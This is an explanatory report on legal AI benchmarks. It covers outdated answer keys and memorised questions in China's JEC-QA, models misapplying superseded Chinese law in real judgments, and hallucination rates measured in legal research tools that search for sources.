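China's Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2021. It replaced several separate statutes, including the Contract Law, the Property Law and the Marriage Law (*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, 2026). JEC-QA came out in 2019, so every question in it predates the Code.

The general limitation period, the time people have to bring most civil claims, was two years until 1 October 2017, when a new statute extended it to three. The Civil Code kept the longer period. Suppose a practice question from 2015 asks how long the period is and offers one, two, three or four years, and the answer key gives two. A model that answers "three" would be marked wrong even though that is the current law, and a model that has learned only the old statute would be marked correct.

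The same mistake could cost a user money. Suppose a lender asks in December 2026 whether she can still sue over a loan that fell due on 1 March 2024. Current law gives her until early March 2027, but under the old rule her time ran out in March 2026, so an answer based on the old key would lead her to abandon a good claim.

Exact-match scoring magnifies the effect of outdated answer keys, because one outdated option can make the key wrong for the whole question. If 2% of the options were outdated and spread at random, about 8% of the questions would contain at least one (1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.078).

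Nobody appears to have published an audit of JEC-QA's answer keys, so the share of wrong keys is unknown. Zhong and colleagues describe removing duplicate questions but not checking the answers. The closest evidence comes from LawBench, another Chinese benchmark. *From Query to Counsel* (2026) reviewed 500 of its test questions and found legal or factual errors in 340. That rate probably doesn't apply to JEC-QA, because the reviewers corrected written answers to consultation questions, which have far more room for error than multiple-choice answers.

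Careful checking reduces such errors but doesn't remove them all. For *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) had a legal assistant, an expert and a committee review each of the 1,042 questions. The reviewers edited 93% of the questions at least once, but one multiple-choice question still had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

Other benchmarks also go out of date. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their Japanese answer keys do not change when the law does. *LegalWorld* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for written legal work, partly addresses this by instructing its AI grader not to lower a mark just because an answer applies current law where the reference answer follows an old rule. This solution does not work when a program scores answers by comparing letters with a fixed key.

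Most of the old keys are probably still right, because a new statute often repeats the old rule, and China's Civil Code kept many earlier rules. However, *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) found that a third of the published legal answers it studied now cite at least one law that is no longer in force. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai law, found that using the wrong version of a law had modest effects. Models that read the current text of an amended law lost about 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, and those that missed a repealed law lost about 0.8 points.

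Outdated answer keys therefore probably lower an up-to-date model's JEC-QA score without making the whole test useless. Even a model with perfect knowledge of today's law would score below 100%. *LegalOne* kept only legal documents from the past five years and prioritized statutes still in force. This makes sense for users who want current law, but it may have lowered its models' JEC-QA scores somewhat.

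### Have the models seen the questions before?

Most of JEC-QA's questions were on public websites before the researchers collected them, and the dataset has been available since 2019. Web text used to train a model may therefore include many of the questions along with their answers.

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, tested for this kind of contamination in SARA, a 2020 set of 376 questions on US tax law. They first showed each model four rewordings of a question, plus "none of the above", to find out which positions in the list it rarely chose. They then put the original question in one of those positions and asked the model to pick the version that matched the dataset. To allow for lucky picks, they calculated

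κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is how often the model picked the original and *p*ₑ is how often it had chosen that position when the original was absent. For example, a model that picks the original 70% of the time, from a position it would otherwise choose 10% of the time, gets 0.60/0.90, or about 67%.

A model may recognise a question without recalling the answer, so the researchers also changed the questions. They altered the amounts in the facts by up to 30%, the figures in the tax rules, or both, and gave the models the rules each time. For each of five models, the table gives the lowest contamination estimate and the percentage of yes-or-no calculation questions it answered correctly.

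| Model | Contamination | Original questions | Facts changed | Rules changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.5% | 99 | 86 | 84 | 75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 96 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% | 98 | 84 | 85 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8% | 80 | 82 | 81 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 24.5% | 80 | 80 | 81 | 80 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored 19 points higher than GPT-4.1 on the original questions but nine points lower when both the facts and the rules had changed. The researchers conclude that contamination had substantially inflated the leading models' scores.

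The drop may have other causes too. For the questions with changed facts, the researchers made false statements by moving the correct tax by only 1% to 5%, which may have made these statements harder to reject than the original false ones. They also computed the new correct answers with a hand-coded version of the tax rules, and any mismatch between that code and the statute would have counted against the models. The experiment is good evidence that memory helped, but it doesn't show exactly how much of the original scores came from memory.

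Evidence from Japan points against memorisation. Shin tested Qwen3.8-27B, the general-purpose model from which XLaw-JP-27B was built, without extra training or retrieved statutes. It averaged 83.4 out of 175 on the 2019 to 2023 bar papers, which had been public for years, and scored 88 on the 2026 paper, which had been public only since the middle of that year. If the model had relied on memorised questions, it should have done better on the older papers.

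The difference of 4.6 points is too small to be conclusive, since one system's total can vary by 10 to 16 points between runs. The exam papers also differ in difficulty, with a pass mark of 81 in 2025 and 99 in 2026. When Shin supplied retrieved statutes, the model scored 104 on the 2026 paper and between 104 and 131 on the older ones, so it no longer did better on the newer paper. Shin concludes only that the oldest papers gave the model no visible advantage.

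A model can also do well on a law test without having memorised it. Contributors wrote new questions for Manrique and colleagues' Colombian benchmark, many of them at workshops between November 2025 and March 2026, so few are likely to have been in any model's training data. Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly.

No comparable test on JEC-QA seems to have been published. The scores do rule out one possibility, which is that the leading models have memorised most of the keys, because they would then score far above 65%. Partial memory could still matter. If a model remembered the answers to 20% of the questions, its accuracy *r* on the rest would satisfy

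0.20 + 0.80*r* = 0.65, so *r* ≈ 0.56.

Its score on new questions of the same kind would then be about 56%, nine points lower. Outdated answer keys could help to detect this memorisation. If a model gives the old answer of two years to a JEC-QA question but gives three years for a reworded version, it has probably memorised the question.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

The options in a JEC-QA question identify the legal issues. For example, the options in the question about Bob's sixteenth birthday name robbery, theft and intentional homicide. A person seeking legal advice describes what happened, and the adviser usually has to work out which rules matter. At least one JEC-QA option is also always correct, so a model never has to answer that every option is wrong or that the facts are incomplete.

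Manrique and colleagues tested 15 models, without internet access, on a benchmark about Colombian law. The benchmark has 305 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct option out of four, and 737 questions that need a written answer. Two AI judges compared each written answer with an expert's reference answer and scored its correctness from 0 to 1.

| Model | Multiple choice | Written answers |
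|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.905 | 0.447 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.859 | 0.451 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.728 | 0.359 |
| Command R | 0.577 | 0.329 |

The two formats ranked the 15 models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean identical orders. A multiple-choice test is therefore an easy way to find out which general-purpose models are likely to write better legal answers, but it is a poor guide to how good those answers are. Across all models, 39.2% of the written answers scored below 0.3 and only 5.9% above 0.7.

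The two columns use different scales, however, so a score of 0.447 doesn't mean that 44.7% of Gemini's answers were right. Three-quarters of the written score depends on how closely the points in an answer match those in the reference, and points that aren't in the reference lower the score even if they are true. An answer with three of the reference's four points and three extra ones would get 0.6 on this part. Some of the gap between the columns therefore comes from stricter marking.

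In a sample of 350 questions, only about half of the legal rules the models cited were correct, according to a separate AI judge. Legal experts checked some of its verdicts. The other citations were to the wrong rule or to one that does not exist. JEC-QA answers contain no citations, so the score cannot measure such errors.

*CLaw* (2025) found a similar weakness in Chinese law. Given the text of a provision, the best model, Doubao-1.5-Pro, identified the right article 58.8% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 55.8%. The models were much less accurate at identifying the right paragraph within an article. Some answers across the benchmark came from an outdated version of the statute. DeepSeek-R1 has one of the highest JEC-QA scores, but a user who asked it where a rule came from would often have received the wrong article number.

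A lay reader also can't judge whether an answer is correct by how well it seems to fit the question. In the Colombian test, models that gave more relevant answers tended to give less correct ones, with a rank correlation of −0.46. Qwen2.5 72B had the highest relevance score, 0.824, but scored only 0.340 for correctness.

Asking for reasons can also change which answer a model gives. In *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026), a study of Taiwanese law, a Llama model answered 68.8% of the criminal-law questions correctly when it gave only the answer, but 46.0% when it also had to explain. Three other models' scores changed by less than five points, so the effect is not always this large. The study did not fully audit whether correct answers on mainland Chinese benchmarks rest on the right law, and leaves that to future work.

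JEC-QA gives zero for both a wrong answer and a blank, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. The Delhi judges' examinations, by contrast, deduct marks for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing directly on a general knowledge test. It reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* put the rate for Gemini 4 Argon at 4%.

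Suppose two models each know the answers to 65 of 100 legal questions and guess at these rates on the other 35. The first would give about 21 wrong answers and the second about one. They would get the same JEC-QA score, or the first would score slightly higher if some of its guesses were lucky. Someone acting on the answers would be much safer with the second. The rates on legal questions may differ, and nobody can work them out from a JEC-QA score.

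Sometimes the best response to a legal question is to ask for missing information. Two of the ten hardest multiple-choice questions in the Colombian benchmark concerned a 2014 government resolution that the researchers had not supplied. A lawyer would ask to see it, but the models had to choose an option, and at most one of the 15 chose correctly on each question. *LexPilot* (2026), a test of consultation in Chinese civil cases, handles this better. When a case in the test lacks a decisive fact, the right response is to name the missing fact, explain why it matters and ask about it, without predicting the outcome.

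Even a correct answer to a JEC-QA question may leave out what a person needs to do next. In China, a demand for payment can restart the three-year limitation period, so a safe step for the lender with the unpaid loan would be to send the borrower a written demand now and keep proof of it. A model that chose "three years" without mentioning this would still get full marks.

### LegalOne-8B in an examination and in an interview

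LegalOne-8B scored 62.36% on JEC-QA, three points more than GPT-5, but it came last of 26 models in *DLawBench*, where models interview a simulated client and then write a legal memo. Its legal reasoning score averaged 0.076 out of 1. That average includes American law, which its developers did not train it for, but it also came last on the Chinese cases alone, with 0.101.

The researchers did not test GPT-5 itself, but three later versions, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, took the top three places. The table shows how some of these models did on JEC-QA in February 2026 and on the Chinese consultations later that year.

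| Model | JEC-QA | Legal reasoning in Chinese consultations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.46% | 0.304 |
| LegalOne-8B | 62.36% | 0.101 |
| GPT-5 | 59.35% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.15% | 0.385 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 0.554 |

LegalOne-8B is much smaller than the leading models, and small models may be worse at keeping track of a long conversation. But size cannot fully explain the mismatch between the tests. DeepSeek-R1, a very large model, had the second-highest JEC-QA score in the February test but came only 22nd in the consultations. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored lower than R1 on JEC-QA but did better in the consultations. The two teams may have used different versions or settings of these models, so this reversal is only suggestive.

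The consultation format probably hurt LegalOne-8B as well. Its developers trained it largely to give one worked answer to one request. In DLawBench, a model has at most ten turns with the client and must decide after each reply whether to ask another question or submit its memo. An empty or failed memo scores zero. LegalOne-8B may have failed to submit many of its memos, which could explain why it scored only 0.276 for supporting its claims on the Chinese cases, while the next-lowest model scored 0.622.

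Missing memos could explain much of LegalOne-8B's very low score, but probably not its distance from the leaders. If the memos it did submit were as well supported as the next-lowest model's, it submitted roughly 44% of the required memos (0.276/0.622), and its average reasoning score on those was about 0.23 (0.101/0.44). That score would move it from 26th place to 24th, still with less than half of GPT-5.2's score.

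LegalOne-8B's training may also explain why it did so well on JEC-QA. Before the last stage, it scored 56.37%, three points below GPT-5. In that stage, its developers rewarded correct answers on several kinds of task, including multiple-choice questions with 16 options. JEC-QA has 15 possible answers to each question, so this was close to practising for the test. The developers also say the later stages included little of the general material that would help preserve the model's other abilities, which may have left it worse at following instructions in a conversation.

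The training taught LegalOne-8B more than how to answer multiple-choice questions. On the writing tasks in LexEval, another Chinese benchmark, an AI judge gave it 68.95 and GPT-5 72.88. LegalOne-8B could apparently write a reasonable answer when it was given the facts. But it asked DLawBench's Chinese clients only 15% of the questions that legal experts considered necessary, compared with 64% for GPT-5.5.

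This may also limit how far the Colombian result applies to specialised models. Multiple-choice scores there predicted which models would write better answers, but none of the 15 models was a specialist legal model. A developer can raise a model's score by training it on questions like those in the test, without improving the other skills that the score usually predicts. Someone using JEC-QA scores to choose a model to advise clients would have preferred LegalOne-8B to GPT-5, and DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V3.2, but the consultation results suggest that both choices would have been mistakes.

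## Do models apply the law they know to real cases?

Courts often have to apply a law that has since been replaced. If someone signed a guarantee in 2016, a new statute took effect in 2021 and the case came to trial in 2023, the older rules usually decide it, because new laws generally do not apply to earlier events. A model can lose marks on JEC-QA for giving current law because the answer keys are old, but a model that always gives current law will also get many real disputes wrong.

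### Old and new law in Chinese judgments

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) introduced TALD-Bench, the largest test of whether models apply the law they know to real cases. TALD stands for "temporal applicable-law determination", or working out which version of a law applies. The benchmark uses 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. In half of them the judge cited the Civil Code, and in the other half an earlier statute, such as the Contract Law. A model reads the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and lists the provisions that apply.

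The score for a case is

(provisions for which the model and the judge chose the same version) / (provisions that either of them chose).

Suppose a judge decides a dispute over a 2019 sale under two provisions of the old Contract Law, one on breach and one on agreed damages. A model cites the same provision on breach, but it cites the Civil Code's provision on agreed damages and adds a provision on interest that the judge did not use. The model and the judge cited four different provisions in total and agreed on one, so the score is 1/4. A model that cited the Civil Code for both breach and agreed damages would score zero, even though it identified both legal issues correctly.

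The researchers tested nine models, each with a thorough reasoning setting. The table's last column gives their old-law scores after a short hint about dates.

| Model | New-law cases | Old-law cases | Old-law cases with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.843 | 0.135 | 0.474 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.820 | 0.014 | 0.113 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.800 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.798 | 0.028 | 0.386 |
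| GLM-4.7 | 0.787 | 0.080 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.765 | 0.020 | 0.350 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.746 | 0.092 | 0.394 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.730 | 0.148 | 0.330 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.701 | 0.237 | 0.416 |

Every model scored at least 0.70 when the Civil Code governed, but none reached 0.25 when an earlier statute did. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors came from citing the Civil Code where the judge had applied an earlier statute, and at most 14% came from the reverse. Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost the same as a model that ignored dates and always cited the Civil Code.

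Newer models do better but still favour the new law. On old-law cases, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.410 at medium reasoning effort, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 0.279 and 0.323 depending on its setting. Compared with no reasoning, medium effort raised Sol's old-law score from 0.124 to 0.410 but lowered its new-law score from 0.788 to 0.682. The average of the two scores rose from 0.456 to 0.546, so a shift from applying new law to applying old law explains only part of the old-law gain.

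### Knowledge, effort and hints

The researchers first checked whether the nine models knew the old law. They wrote 50 questions that each quoted a provision and asked which of two statutes it came from. For example, one provision lets a dead child's descendants inherit that child's share. The Civil Code extends this right to the children of a dead brother or sister, so a model has to remember that the narrower rule comes from the earlier Succession Law. The models scored between 0.88 and 1.00, where guessing would give 0.50.

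Another 16 questions asked which law applies in a stated situation. For example, the Civil Code applies to a dispute over performance after the Code took effect, even if the contract predates the Code. Every model scored above 0.80. Models that usually chose the wrong version of the law in real cases could therefore answer most questions about the rules for choosing the right one.

More reasoning effort made little difference to several models. Extra reasoning does not help if it starts from the wrong statute and does not correct that choice. On old-law cases, Opus 4.6 scored between 0.014 and 0.026 across four effort levels, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 0.131 and 0.146 across three. GPT-5.4 improved from 0.021 without reasoning to 0.237 at high effort. Qwen3-30B did worse with reasoning, scoring 0.292 in the version that answers directly and 0.020 in the version that reasons first.

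The hint in the table was to pay attention to the timing of events, the period in which a law has effect, and retroactivity (applying a law to earlier events). It raised all nine scores, by 10 to 36 points, without specifying which version to choose.

A longer hint added that new laws generally do not apply to earlier events, and listed some exceptions. It raised Qwen3-80B to 0.512 and GLM-4.7 to 0.435, but brought Opus 4.6 only to 0.156 and did not improve Qwen3-235B further. Models that answered directly gained much less from either hint. DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning rose from 0.013 to 0.080 with the longer hint, and the direct version of Qwen3-30B fell to 0.164. Reasoning seems to help mainly when something prompts the model to think about dates.

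Qwen3-80B may check the date unprompted in only about 5% of old-law cases. This rough estimate divides its score without the longer hint (0.028) by its score with it (0.512). It assumes that the hint makes the model check the date in every case and that the model never gets an old-law case right without checking. Failing to consider the date can't fully explain Opus 4.6's results, because it still failed most old-law cases when told to consider dates.

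The researchers also measured how certain four models were while they reasoned about versions. At each relevant point in the reasoning, they calculated the entropy of the model's prediction of the next word or piece of a word,

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each possible continuation. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more options. With the longer hint, Qwen3-30B's average rose from 0.315 to 0.462. For a choice between two words, that is like moving from odds of about 90:10 to about 83:17. All four models became both less certain and more accurate. This would fit a model that had been settling on the Civil Code too quickly, although the researchers note that entropy does not show whether a model considered more legal alternatives.

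### How much weight can the results bear?

Each run used 100 cases from each half of the dataset, and most results average four runs. The scores are therefore based on at most 400 of the 25,978 cases in each half. That is enough to establish the main result, because the smallest gap between new and old law, GPT-5.4's, is 46 points, and the standard errors are all below three points. Small differences between models are much less reliable.

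The labels are a more serious limitation, because the researchers took the correct answer from the statutes that each judge cited. Judges sometimes cite the wrong version, and they do not always cite every provision that supports their decision, so a model could lose marks for a sound answer. Two legally trained researchers checked about 1% of the judgments, but only to see whether the software had extracted the text correctly. Errors in the labels probably lower the scores in both halves. They could explain the whole gap only if judges had wrongly cited old law in most of the old-law cases, which is very unlikely.

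The equal split between old-law and new-law cases also doesn't reflect what people ask about. Disputes over events before 2021 are becoming rarer each year, so the average user in 2026 is at less risk than the old-law column suggests. But the same problem returns with every reform, and it is worst in the first few years, when most disputes still concern events from before the change.

Models show a similar pattern on Korean law. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) gave models a summary of a real case and a description of how the law had changed, then asked when the events and the trial must have taken place for the court to reach the same result. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 answered 60.0% of the questions correctly when the new rule governed and 5.3% when the old rule did. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%, so the model systematically chose wrong answers on the old-rule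 questions. The questions described the change in the law, so missing knowledge of it cannot explain the errors. At high reasoning effort the scores were 76.7% and 49.3%, so reasoning helped much more than it helped most models on the Chinese cases. The old-rule questions may also be inherently harder, since some depend on the dates of both the act and the trial.

### Does better recall bring better reasoning?

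Models that remember statutes well are usually better at analysing cases. *CLaw*, a 2025 benchmark, tests both skills. Its first part covers all 306 Chinese national statutes in 424 versions, and no model matched more than 58.8% of provisions to the right article number. Its second part uses 254 guiding cases, which China's highest court publishes as references for other judges. Ten models answered the central legal question in each case, and an AI judge compared their reasoning with the court's.

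Across the ten models, the correlation between recall and case reasoning was 0.61 when recall meant finding the right article and 0.70 when it also meant finding the right paragraph. Squaring the higher figure gives 0.49, so differences in recall account for about half of the variation in reasoning scores. With only ten models, the true value of the higher correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

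Doubao-1.5-Pro was best at finding the right article but ranked seventh for case reasoning, with 71.5 out of 100. GPT-4.1 was much worse at finding the article but scored 78.5 for reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest reasoning score, 84.8. These scores are probably too high for all the models, because the case descriptions included the court's decision and the models only had to explain it.

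Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBam*, had 32 models write full legal opinions on 81 practice cases for the German state examination in public law. Separately, the models had to recite provisions from memory, given only the name of the statute and the number. Models that recited more accurately also tended to write better opinions, with a rank correlation of 0.92, or 0.75 after the researchers controlled for general ability. This suggests that knowledge of the law and the ability to apply it develop together.

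The researchers then gave seven models the full text of the provisions cited in the reference solution, which a user couldn't do without already having the solution. This supplied the law and largely settled which provisions to use, but scores rose by only 2 to 6 points out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, went from 43.8 to 47.9. If missing knowledge had been the main obstacle, the gain should have been much larger. Good recall may partly reflect training on a lot of German legal writing, which would also have taught a model how to build an argument.

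Without such help, models left out most of the relevant law. The reference solutions cited 52 provisions on average, while the models cited about 14.5. The case descriptions named only about four, so the models had to identify the rest from the facts.

### What experts found in Japanese examination answers

Misapplied principles are harder to count than wrong versions because someone has to read the argument. Choi and colleagues checked the citations in their 189 Japanese bar examination answers and also asked seven experts from a law faculty, one for each subject, to mark the answers. GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the answers, which covered 21 questions from the written papers of 2021 to 2023.

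The average mark was 25.6 out of 100, and a candidate who scores below 25 fails outright. The experts graded no answers "excellent", 10 "good", 17 "adequate" and 162 "poor". The answers were worst in civil law, where GPT-4o averaged 0.7 when it was given only the question.

A typical question in this examination describes a long series of events. In one, a trader agrees to buy five kilograms of matsutake mushrooms for 500,000 yen, with payment on delivery at the seller's warehouse. Several more events follow, and the candidate must then say whether the seller can demand the price. To answer, the candidate has to decide which events matter and which rules apply to them.

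The experts commented on 104 of the answers, and different kinds of help reduced different complaints. When the models had only the question, 28% of the comments objected to the format, such as fragments in bullet points where the examination expects a continuous argument. This fell to 6% after the models had seen sample answers, but complaints about weak application of the law to the facts fell only from 36% to 31%. Supplying the statutes barely changed this share either.

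Giving the models the statutes raised Claude 3 Opus's average from 30.4 to 37.1, but o3 and GPT-4o gained only about a point each. Only one expert marked each subject, so a strict marker could have lowered a whole subject's marks. The researchers also warn against comparing the marks with those of real candidates. The comments are better evidence than the marks because they show which weaknesses persisted even when the models had the statutes.

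### Why knowing a rule is not the same as choosing it

A question about a legal rule usually contains the cue needed to recall it, and so do the options in a multiple-choice exam, but in a real case the reader has to find that cue among the facts.

A German example shows the difference between knowing a rule and applying it. In March 2017 a police officer stops a driver who smells of alcohol and orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is available. German police have been able to do this in drink-driving cases since 24 August 2017. A model may correctly state both the current rule and the date it took effect when asked about either. To decide the case, it must also recognize that the stop took place five months before the change. If most of its training text on blood samples describes the current rule, the facts will lead it to recall that rule, and nothing in the description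 of the case indicates that the date matters.

*RuleTrek* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in six fields including tax, scores identifying the relevant rules separately from applying them. The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 62.47% for identifying the rules and 60.43% for applying them when given the correct ones.

Some evidence counts against treating knowing the law and applying it as separate abilities. The knowledge tests may have been too easy, since choosing between two named statutes is much simpler than recalling the right version unaided. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LexKairos*, asked models to name the version of a Chinese statute in force on a given date. The best score was only about 61%, and GPT-5.4 scored about 60%. In most of the errors, the model named the right statute but gave the wrong version or none at all. Some apparent failures to apply the law in TALD-Bench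 may therefore be due to gaps in knowledge. But GPT-5.4's old-law score of 0.237 is still far below 60%, and many TALD-Bench cases require only a choice between the Civil Code and the statute it replaced.

The separation also looks doubtful in French tax law, where models did well as soon as they had the right text. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) reports that 11 models averaged 3.0% from memory and 98.3% when a search system gave them the versions of the law in force on the relevant date. However, a program marked these answers by looking for particular figures and phrases, so many questions probably needed little more than finding the right number in the text.

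*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), the source of the blood-sample case, found a smaller effect. On 113 questions that depended on an older version of one provision, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome 35% of the time from memory and about 80% of the time when given provisions from the right date. Even with those provisions, its reasoning was fully correct in only about half of the answers. The researchers conclude that models can generally do the reasoning once they have the right version, and describe their evidence for a built-in preference for recent law as mixed.

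The researchers tested the TALD-Bench hints only on old-law cases, where any push towards older statutes would raise the score. The hints may therefore have made the models favour older law without improving their judgement, as would be the case if they lowered new-law scores by as much. A better test would give a model the same facts twice, with the events dated before the reform in one version and after it in the other. A model that applies the law it knows should change its answer if and only if the date changes.

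## Do search and citations make legal answers reliable?

Legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches for relevant documents so that the model does not have to answer from memory. This reduces errors, but the search can also go wrong.

Suppose a lawyer asks such a tool how US courts now judge laws that restrict abortion. The tool first searches a database of statutes and judgments for passages that resemble the question. It may match words, or it may convert the question and every passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and pick the closest matches. It then gives the best passages and the question to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare this to an open-book exam.

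The search may miss the text that matters. In a legal system built on precedent, the answer may be spread over several judgments from different decades, and on a new question there may be no document that settles it. The search used with JEC-QA in 2019 found every relevant passage for fewer than half of the questions.

A search may also return a passage that matches the question but no longer applies, or applies only in another jurisdiction. When asked about abortion, LexisNexis's tool Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from a 1992 judgment, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The old judgment discusses abortion at length, so its text matches the question well, but you can't tell from the text that it is no longer law.

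Even when the search finds the right passages, the model may write something they do not contain. Magesh and colleagues point out that a model may have been trained on far more text about a general rule than about an exception, and may follow its training rather than the retrieved passage. In one of their tests, a tool from Westlaw cited a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules for the claim that certain deadlines are "jurisdictional", meaning that a court cannot excuse a missed one. The Supreme Court had ruled the other way on a related deadline in 2004.

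### The first measurements

The best-known early hallucination rates come from *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), in which Dahl and colleagues asked models without a legal database about US federal court cases. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives the rates as 58% for GPT-4, 69% for GPT-3.5 and 88% for Llama 2.

In one task, models had to state the main ruling of a case, given its citation and year. Dahl and colleagues marked these answers by comparing two outputs from the same model and counting a hallucination if they contradicted each other. This method can miss errors because two matching answers can both be wrong. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, later checked 300 of the answers by hand and could confirm only 42 as correct.

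By then, vendors were promoting RAG as the solution. In February 2024, an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in the company's research tool. LexisNexis promised answers "grounded in the closed universe of authoritative content".

Magesh and colleagues tested these claims with more than 200 questions. They registered the questions in advance so that they could not change them to fit the results. They checked every answer by hand and counted it as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. They counted an answer as incomplete if it failed to address the question or gave no citation for its claims.

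By this definition, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, and GPT-4, without a legal database, on 43%. Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. A tool can have a low hallucination rate because it often fails to answer. Thomson Reuters's other product, Ask Practical Law AI, also hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, but it gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. Fewer than 40% of its answers were complete, and more than 40% of those contained a hallucination (17/40), compared with about 21% for Lexis+ AI (17/82) and 44% for Westlaw's tool (33/75).

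The researchers wrote the questions to expose weaknesses, so these rates do not describe ordinary legal research. Some questions contained false premises. In an earlier trial not counted in these rates, the researchers asked a question based on the false premise that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the decision that legalised same-sex marriage. Ask Practical Law AI answered as if she had and added more false details.

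The products have also changed since the study. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) argues that the study should be read with caution because it tested older versions. That is a fair objection to quoting 17% or 33% as current rates, but it does not establish the current rates. Lawyers still need to check these tools' answers. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites an October 2026 ruling about court filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

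### Errors per claim and errors per answer

A legal answer usually makes many claims, so an error rate can count flawed claims or flawed answers. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), of the University of Luxembourg, measured both in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* They tested eight RAG systems. Each combined one of two search methods, BM25 (which searches by keyword) or E5 (which searches by meaning), with one of four language models. The systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code.

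The evaluation split each answer into claims and labelled each one supported, contradicted or neither. The claim-level rate in the table is the average share of an answer's claims that were labelled contradicted or neither. The answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one such claim.

| Search and model | GDPR: claims per answer | GDPR: claim-level rate | GDPR: answer-level rate | Civil code: claims per answer | Civil code: claim-level rate | Civil code: answer-level rate |
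|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 7.5 | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| BM25, GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 6.9 | 4.1% | 15.5% |
| BM25, Mixtral-8x7B | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% | 6.4 | 16.4% | 41.1% |
| BM25, Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 4.6% | 29.5% | 6.1 | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| E5, GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 6.2 | 4.9% | 22.0% |
| E5, GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 4.3 | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| E5, Mixtral-8x7B | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% | 4.0 | 4.7% | 13.7% |
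| E5, Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 5.7 | 11.2% | 32.1% |

GPT-5 with keyword search looks almost faultless by the first measure. On the GDPR, only 1.5% of its claims lacked support. But its answers contained 17.9 claims on average. If each claim had a 1.5% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, the share of answers with at least one flaw would be

1 − (1 − 0.015)^17.9 ≈ 0.24.

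The observed share was 20.1%, or 30 of the 149 answers, which is within the margin of error of the prediction. But 15 of the 30 flawed answers contained two or more unsupported claims, so the errors do seem to cluster, which reduces the number of answers they affect.

A model can have a low rate of flawed claims but a high rate of flawed answers, partly because long answers contain more claims. On GDPR questions, Mixtral-8x7B with E5 had three times GPT-5's rate of flawed claims, but its answers were a third as long, and almost the same share of them had a flaw. GPT-5's answers give readers more correct information, but readers have to look for the flaw among about 18 claims instead of six.

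Neither search method was better for every model. Switching from BM25 to E5 lowered GPT-4's answer-level error rate on both laws but raised GPT-5's, from 20.1% to 36.2% on the GDPR and from 8.3% to 22.0% on the civil code. Knowing which model a legal product uses is therefore not enough to infer its error rate.

An unsupported claim may still be true. Das and colleagues also report a strict rate, which counts only contradicted claims. It should never exceed the ordinary rate, which also counts unsupported claims, yet for GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code it is twice as high (16.6% of answers against 8.3%). The two measures presumably compare claims with different texts, so the ordinary rate is not a reliable upper limit on the share of answers that contradict the law.

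### False premises and types of user

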